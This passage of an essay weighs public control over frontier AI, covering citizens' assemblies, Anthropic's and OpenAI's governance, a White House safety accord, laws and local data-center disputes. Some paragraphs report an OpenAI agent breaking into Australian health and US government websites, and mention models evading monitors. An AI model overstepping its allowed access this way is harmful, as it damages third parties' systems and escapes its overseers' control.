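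Amodei has partly answered this elsewhere. In February he said that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that he would not do this now because legislation is so slow. In September he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which doesn't address whether anyone should develop it. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, has gone further, saying that "democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances" (quoted by Gardels in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*).

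The companies have a reasonable excuse for not holding a vote for the whole industry themselves. If Anthropic held one and stopped when the public voted no, its rivals could continue, so only governments could enforce the result. But a company could still ask the public about its own next model, or ask a government to hold the wider vote.

Lovely is less convincing when he predicts that no public would agree to build such a technology. In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, was deciding whether Harvard could build a laboratory for research that combined DNA from different species. The mayor feared a plague. The city council halted the riskier experiments while a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, heard evidence for months. City officials had appointed the members rather than choosing them by lottery, but few were specialists. *When the Future Came to City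 Hall* (Observer, 2026) recounts that the board let the research proceed under safeguards much like those scientists had proposed a year earlier, and the council made them law.

The Cambridge residents could have said no, but chose to set conditions instead. Observer credits the clear rules with making the city a center of biotechnology. Having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology there probably mattered more, but the rules evidently didn't drive the industry away. A decision about superintelligence would be harder than the board's, which concerned one laboratory that the council could inspect or close.

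### A world assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang want a global assembly, independent of both AI developers and national governments, to serve as a trusted witness in the AI race. They had already called for a global assembly in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, which they wrote with Andrew Sorota in 2023.

In August 2026, Landemore proposed reaching such an assembly in three stages, in case there is too little time for a slower process:

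1. Within months, AI companies use their chatbots to ask people worldwide what AI should do and what it should never do. Models combine the answers into a draft.
2. People discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as moderators.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the text. The United Nations would be its natural convener.

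No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but critics can hold against them. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favorable deals on chips.

The first stage would rely on the companies whose power the process is meant to limit. Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and less varied ones. If such models summarized a global consultation, they could leave out the disagreements it is supposed to reveal. Using several models might expose some of this bias, and the later stages could correct it if they took place.

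It would also be hard to convene a citizens' assembly that the American and Chinese governments both trusted as a witness. If a lottery gave everyone in the world an equal chance, an assembly of 1,000 would include about 170 people from China and 40 from the United States. American officials might object to those numbers, and the Chinese members might not be able to contradict their government safely. The assembly would need inspectors to detect a secret training run, but its members could choose the inspectors and decide how much risk was too much. That would meet Landemore and Tang's objection that evaluators now apply the companies' own limits.

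*World citizen assembly about AI announcement* raises a different danger, that a global assembly might meet only once and ask the wrong question. If a climate assembly in the early 1970s had decided that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait, politicians might have cited that decision for decades. An assembly on AI therefore needs to meet again as the technology changes. The practical obstacles are also large. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a global assembly that was already being set up, but its first subject was climate.

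### A council that chooses constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller scheme that one government could enforce. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by developers, universities, nonprofits, and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of the three.

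A developer could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also thinks other large customers would eventually prefer models that meet the same standard. The council could therefore have more influence than an assembly that only writes a report, at least over companies that want the government's business.

Social choice theory is useful here because the voting rule could change the outcome. Suppose 60 members favor constitutions that stress safety, 40 favor ones that stress users' freedom, and there are three of each kind. If each member votes for three and the top three win, all the winners stress safety. A proportional rule would choose two that stress safety and one that stresses freedom. That seems fairer to the minority, but developers may adopt any of the three winners, so every developer could pick the one that 60 members opposed.

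People outside the council would also shape its choices. Experts from government and industry would prepare the members' training materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would vet those materials and test models trained under each constitution. This would help members who know little about AI, but an administration determined to win the race with China could influence the agency. Lovely's objection also applies, because the council would decide how models behave but have no say in whether anyone builds them.

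### Himmelreich's case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich would question whether either body is needed. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that broad public participation in AI decisions takes too much time and money, duplicates work that legislatures and agencies already do, and can distract people from more important moral problems. If a bank's AI unfairly denies loans, for example, a panel on the AI might overlook unfair lending rules that also apply when humans decide. He would rather make existing institutions more democratic.

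His point about the burden of participation is strong if the public has to take part in every decision. The Snohomish assembly used about 1,160 hours of its members' time, more than half a year of full-time work, to advise one county. Holding a similar assembly at each of the five stages above would take about 5,800 hours for a single AI system. People with small children or several jobs would find it hardest to attend, so more participation could give more influence to people who already have plenty of it. Bachmann and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting regulators or advocacy groups represent the public.

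Supporters answer that deliberation also builds trust. Rose reports that trust in Taiwan's government increased from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020 as it introduced new ways for citizens to take part. But Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the early pandemic unusually well, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from participation.

Himmelreich's objection about existing institutions is weaker when the decision is whether to build superintelligence. A legislature could make that decision, but if it leaves the matter to developers, an assembly wouldn't duplicate its work. The assembly still couldn't replace the legislature, because it can't enforce its answer. Convening one would waste everyone's time if legislators intend to ignore its report.

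Developers can release several models while a citizens' assembly is still hearing evidence. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests using assemblies to set limits before an emergency and to review afterward whether officials respected them. For instance, an assembly could decide what level of danger justifies stopping a training run, and officials would then judge whether a particular model has reached it.

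The Cambridge council dealt with the same problem by halting the riskier experiments until the residents had finished deliberating. A legislature that wanted citizens to decide whether to build superintelligence could pause the most dangerous training for a fixed period and promise a public vote on the citizens' report. It would have to accept the drawbacks of the delay before knowing what the citizens would conclude.

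## Who holds power over AI development now

As of December 2026, the company that builds a model usually decides whether to release it, and a few public authorities can demand information or step in afterward. No legislature has paused frontier training to let citizens decide whether it should continue. Companies have made safety promises, but most of these carry no penalty if broken.

### Anthropic's two special shares

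Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, so anyone can now own part of the company, but doing so brings very little say in how it is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, shows that the holders of two shares with no economic value have most of the control.

One class of Anthropic's shares belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets its trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors. Another class belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, so four people can outvote all other shareholders on those matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas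 from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote".

If a new model failed an important safety test and Amodei wanted to release it anyway, the directors elected by the trust could outvote him. If they refused, the trustees could replace them, and Amodei could not use the founders' share to stop this because it has no vote on those seats. But the trustees could not dismiss him directly because, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they can act only through the board.

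On paper, the trust is a serious check on the founders. The public has no part in it, because the trustees elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, who once ran the U.S. central bank, and they may well use their power wisely. But they are not democratically accountable, because the public cannot sanction, overrule or replace them. Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the rules governing the trust were still secret.

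The founders' share will disappear once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for investors to take over the board quickly. The trust's share has no expiration date.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors weigh these interests. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) promised to report publicly on its work every year, with comments from the trust. That is more than the law requires, but the company still chooses how to measure its success.

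### OpenAI's foundation

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints all the directors of the company that sells ChatGPT. OpenAI committed to this in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a signed agreement that allowed it to restructure. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the foundation can also halt the release of a model. The powers listed on the cover of Anthropic's filing do not give its trustees a direct veto over releases.

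The agreement gives OpenAI a link to democratic accountability that Anthropic's trust lacks. Californians elect their attorney general, who supervises charities and can take them to court. But an attorney general can enforce only the agreement and the law, and neither stops the foundation from approving a risky model.

The foundation's independence is also doubtful, because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, argues that these nine can't be expected to put the mission ahead of investors. To stop a release, most of the foundation's directors might have to overrule a plan they had approved on the company's board. The two who sit only on the foundation's board are the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter. Kolter chairs the committee that reviews the safety of new models,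 so the overlap matters somewhat less for releases than the numbers suggest.

OpenAI's history gives a stronger reason for doubt. On November 17, 2023, its board fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure and Altman returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The directors had the legal power to fire him but could not make the decision last.

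Anthropic's trustees might face the same problem if they tried to stop a profitable model, since employees and investors would have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did in 2023. OpenAI may also face more of that pressure, since it could sell shares to the public in 2027, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

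1. Developers monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They also make sure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

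Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". It has no legal force. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies need not publish the audit results. There is no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass after very different tests.

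If an auditor found that a model could evade its monitors, the company's directors would hear about it, but the accord would not require anyone to tell the government. The accord also created no law against the directors then releasing the model. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. He did not say what powers it would have.

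The outside audits could still be useful, especially at a company that had been evaluating its own work. A company that falsely told customers it had kept its public promises could also face a case for deception. But AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* observes that all six companies already had such controls, and that the accord's terms fall short of what they had publicly demanded that month. It also warns that if Congress later turned the accord into law, smaller developers would have to build systems that the six already have. That could protect the six from competition without giving the public any more control over them.

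### Companies write the reporting rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate tests before release and decide how companies should report incidents. Nobody has to follow its rules until it launches. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, says the companies plan to launch it by early 2027.

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that this arrangement works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The agency can reject the stockbrokers' rules, and a broker whom the industry body expels generally can't do business with the public. No government agency would oversee the AI authority, so a developer that disliked a decision might leave.

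The best argument for letting companies write the first version is that they know how their models fail. They can also agree on a test faster than a legislature can. Their record on reporting incidents is less encouraging. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into the website of Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, the company learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. It then left the case off a list of incidents that it published alongside its own plan for reporting them.

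### Proposals to limit the pace

In November 2026 both companies asked for more than the accord contains. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside tests, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. Under the proposal, government could block dangerous training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

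A 90-day wait is about half the six-month lead that ChinaTalk estimated American companies have over Chinese developers. They could wait once and stay ahead, but several waits in a row might use up the lead unless Chinese progress slowed too. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself. Anthropic could bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small rival. But the proposal would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training, which suggests that holding off competitors is not its only aim.

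Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on November 30 that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise the limit over time, but only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it a quarter has 4, so lower is better. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, developers can make a model much better at using a computer with training that hardly changes how well it predicts text. A limit on perplexity might push them toward that kind of training.

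Who enforces a limit matters more than how developers measure it. If developers only agree on a limit among themselves, any of them can withdraw, and the public has no vote on where it is set. Amodei's version would give officials power over the limit, but only if Congress passed it, and neither proposal binds anyone today.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who reveal serious dangers. Officials can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The law does not let them reject a model before its release.

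The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe have had to document how those models work. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

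Even this law does not let the Commission veto training in California. Developers don't need a license to start training a model, and the Act mainly applies to models that companies place on the European market. The EU has also postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, until December 2027.

In the United States, three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison that Transformer published in December 2026, describes important differences:

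- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harmed other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

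Schiff's bill would come closest to a veto on release, while the SAFE AI Act would cover more of the work before release. That work matters because a model can be dangerous while still in the laboratory, as the incidents during testing showed. None of the proposals is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

International proposals are further from being enforced. On November 23, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of risks, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Six countries and ten companies had already signed a Paris Call, promising to share alerts about serious incidents,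 but neither the United States nor China joined.

| Arrangement | Who could stop a model | Whom a company must tell | If a company breaks the terms | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Its own board | No stated penalty | No |
| Standards Authority | Not settled | Not settled | No public regulator behind it | No; not yet launched |
| Amodei's proposals | The government | Evaluators and officials | Would depend on the law | No |
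| Altman and Brockman's limits | Developers, by agreement | Not settled | Not settled | No |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The state and, for safety plans, the public | Fines | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The company, or the Commission | The EU's AI Office | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal | Yes |
| Three proposals in Congress | A federal regulator | The regulator | Varies by proposal | No |
| British, UN and Paris calls | Nobody new | Paris signatories promise shared alerts | No stated penalty | No |

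### Towns that could say no

Local governments have been able to bargain over data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Officials there can often vote on a particular project with a price attached, which is much closer to an explicit bargain than anything a national public has received. Three decisions from 2025 had very different results:

| | Tucson, Arizona | Saline Township, Michigan | Doña Ana County, New Mexico |
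|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Council refused 7–0 to annex the site | Board refused 4–1 to rezone farmland | Commissioners approved the bonds 4–1 |
| Secrecy | County officials had signed nondisclosure agreements | Regulators approved power contracts with many details blacked out | OpenAI and Oracle announced their role four days after the vote |
| Tax relief | State sales tax exemption | State sales and use tax exemption | Property tax relief through up to $165 billion in bonds |
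| Power | From the local utility | 1.4 gigawatts from the local utility | Gas plants on the site, as first proposed |
| Water | Drinking water at first, then treated wastewater | Closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water | Closed-loop cooling, plus $50 million for local water systems |
| Money offered | A wastewater pipeline and about $250 million in projected taxes over ten years | $14 million for fire services, farmland and community projects | $360 million to the county over 30 years |
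| Outcome | The developer continued outside the city | The developer sued, and the township settled | The project went ahead, and opponents sued |

Tucson had leverage because the developer wanted city water, but withholding it did not stop the project. Residents packed public meetings in the summer of 2025, after reporters had linked the project to Amazon. When the council refused, the developer switched to a design that cools the computers mainly with air and kept the same site, which the county had voted 3–2 to sell. State regulators later approved the project's power agreement.

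Saline Township's refusal lasted only a few weeks. The township, which has roughly 2,300 residents, faced a lawsuit alleging that it was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. Its officials feared the cost of fighting the suit and settled in October 2025, and the site became part of OpenAI's Stargate project. The $14 million comes to about $6,000 per resident, though much of it goes to fire departments that also serve neighboring communities. The township got better terms than it would have without resisting, but it had little chance to refuse the project because it couldn't afford the lawsuit.

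In Doña Ana County, the bonds let the project avoid ordinary property taxes because the county formally owns the property while the developers use it. The developers instead pay the county $12 million a year, roughly $50 per resident. The commissioners could judge the payments, jobs and water use without knowing the customer, but residents who objected to OpenAI itself had no chance to say so before the vote.

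None of the three deals sent money directly to households, and none of these places could refuse the AI itself, because a developer that loses one site can look for another. Three well-known fights can't show how often communities refuse, but they do show that people will bargain over terms when they have something a company needs, and that secrecy and litigation costs can take away much of their bargaining power.

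### Outrun, or left alone on purpose?

One reading of these arrangements is that private power over AI has grown faster than public authority over it. Austin argues that a few executives and officials are making the decisions in closed meetings, without political accountability. Görgen adds that companies that failed to contain their own models are now writing the safety rules, while governments in poorer countries have no say.

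On the other reading, elected governments have looked at AI and chosen light rules. Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on the day he took office in January 2025, and voters could easily have known that he favored less regulation. Congress has also acted. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which left California free to pass its own. Europe chose stricter rules. One would expect such differences if governments still had the power to decide.

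The second reading explains the American rules better than the first, because voters can still replace the officials who chose those rules. Majorities in polls want stricter rules, but legislatures do not have to follow polls.

The first reading is stronger where officials did not know what they were deciding. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the U.S. Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the company did not notice until outside researchers found the intrusions. Congress cannot sensibly choose light rules for a danger that even the developer has missed. Australians also had no vote in the American decision to leave OpenAI lightly regulated, even though one of its agents entered their health system.

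The US government still has the power to make laws about AI, and officials could stop a frontier training run if Congress gave them the authority. But the government often lacks timely information and staff who can judge it. Companies gain power as a result, even when nobody has decided that they should.

### The danger of a stronger state

Giving officials more power would not necessarily give the public more control. In September 2026, according to Austin, Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was already investigating several of them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the accord, revealed the investigation the next morning, and joined Trump's new AI task force days later.

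The incidents may fully justify the investigation. But the accord encourages companies to meet and agree on safety standards, and competition law can punish rivals for some agreements. An administration could therefore tolerate cooperation it liked and threaten companies that cooperated to slow AI development. That would reduce developers' power without giving voters any more.

A badly designed licensing law could make the problem worse. If an official whom the president can dismiss decided which models companies may release, that official could approve models from the president's allies quickly and delay a critic's for months, or demand that a company drop its limits on military use. Anthropic would find it much harder to keep refusing to supply AI for autonomous weapons if the government could refuse to let it sell its next model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also warn that confining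 powerful AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power.

These are reasons to limit a regulator's discretion, and ordinary law can do this. A statute can state the tests in advance, require officials to publish their reasons and let a company appeal to a court. It can also let courts hear complaints that officials approved a dangerous model too easily, which matters because the companies have far more money for lawsuits than the people who bear the risk. These protections slow decisions, but an emergency power to halt training for a few weeks could cover the most urgent cases, provided it expired unless a court or legislature renewed it.
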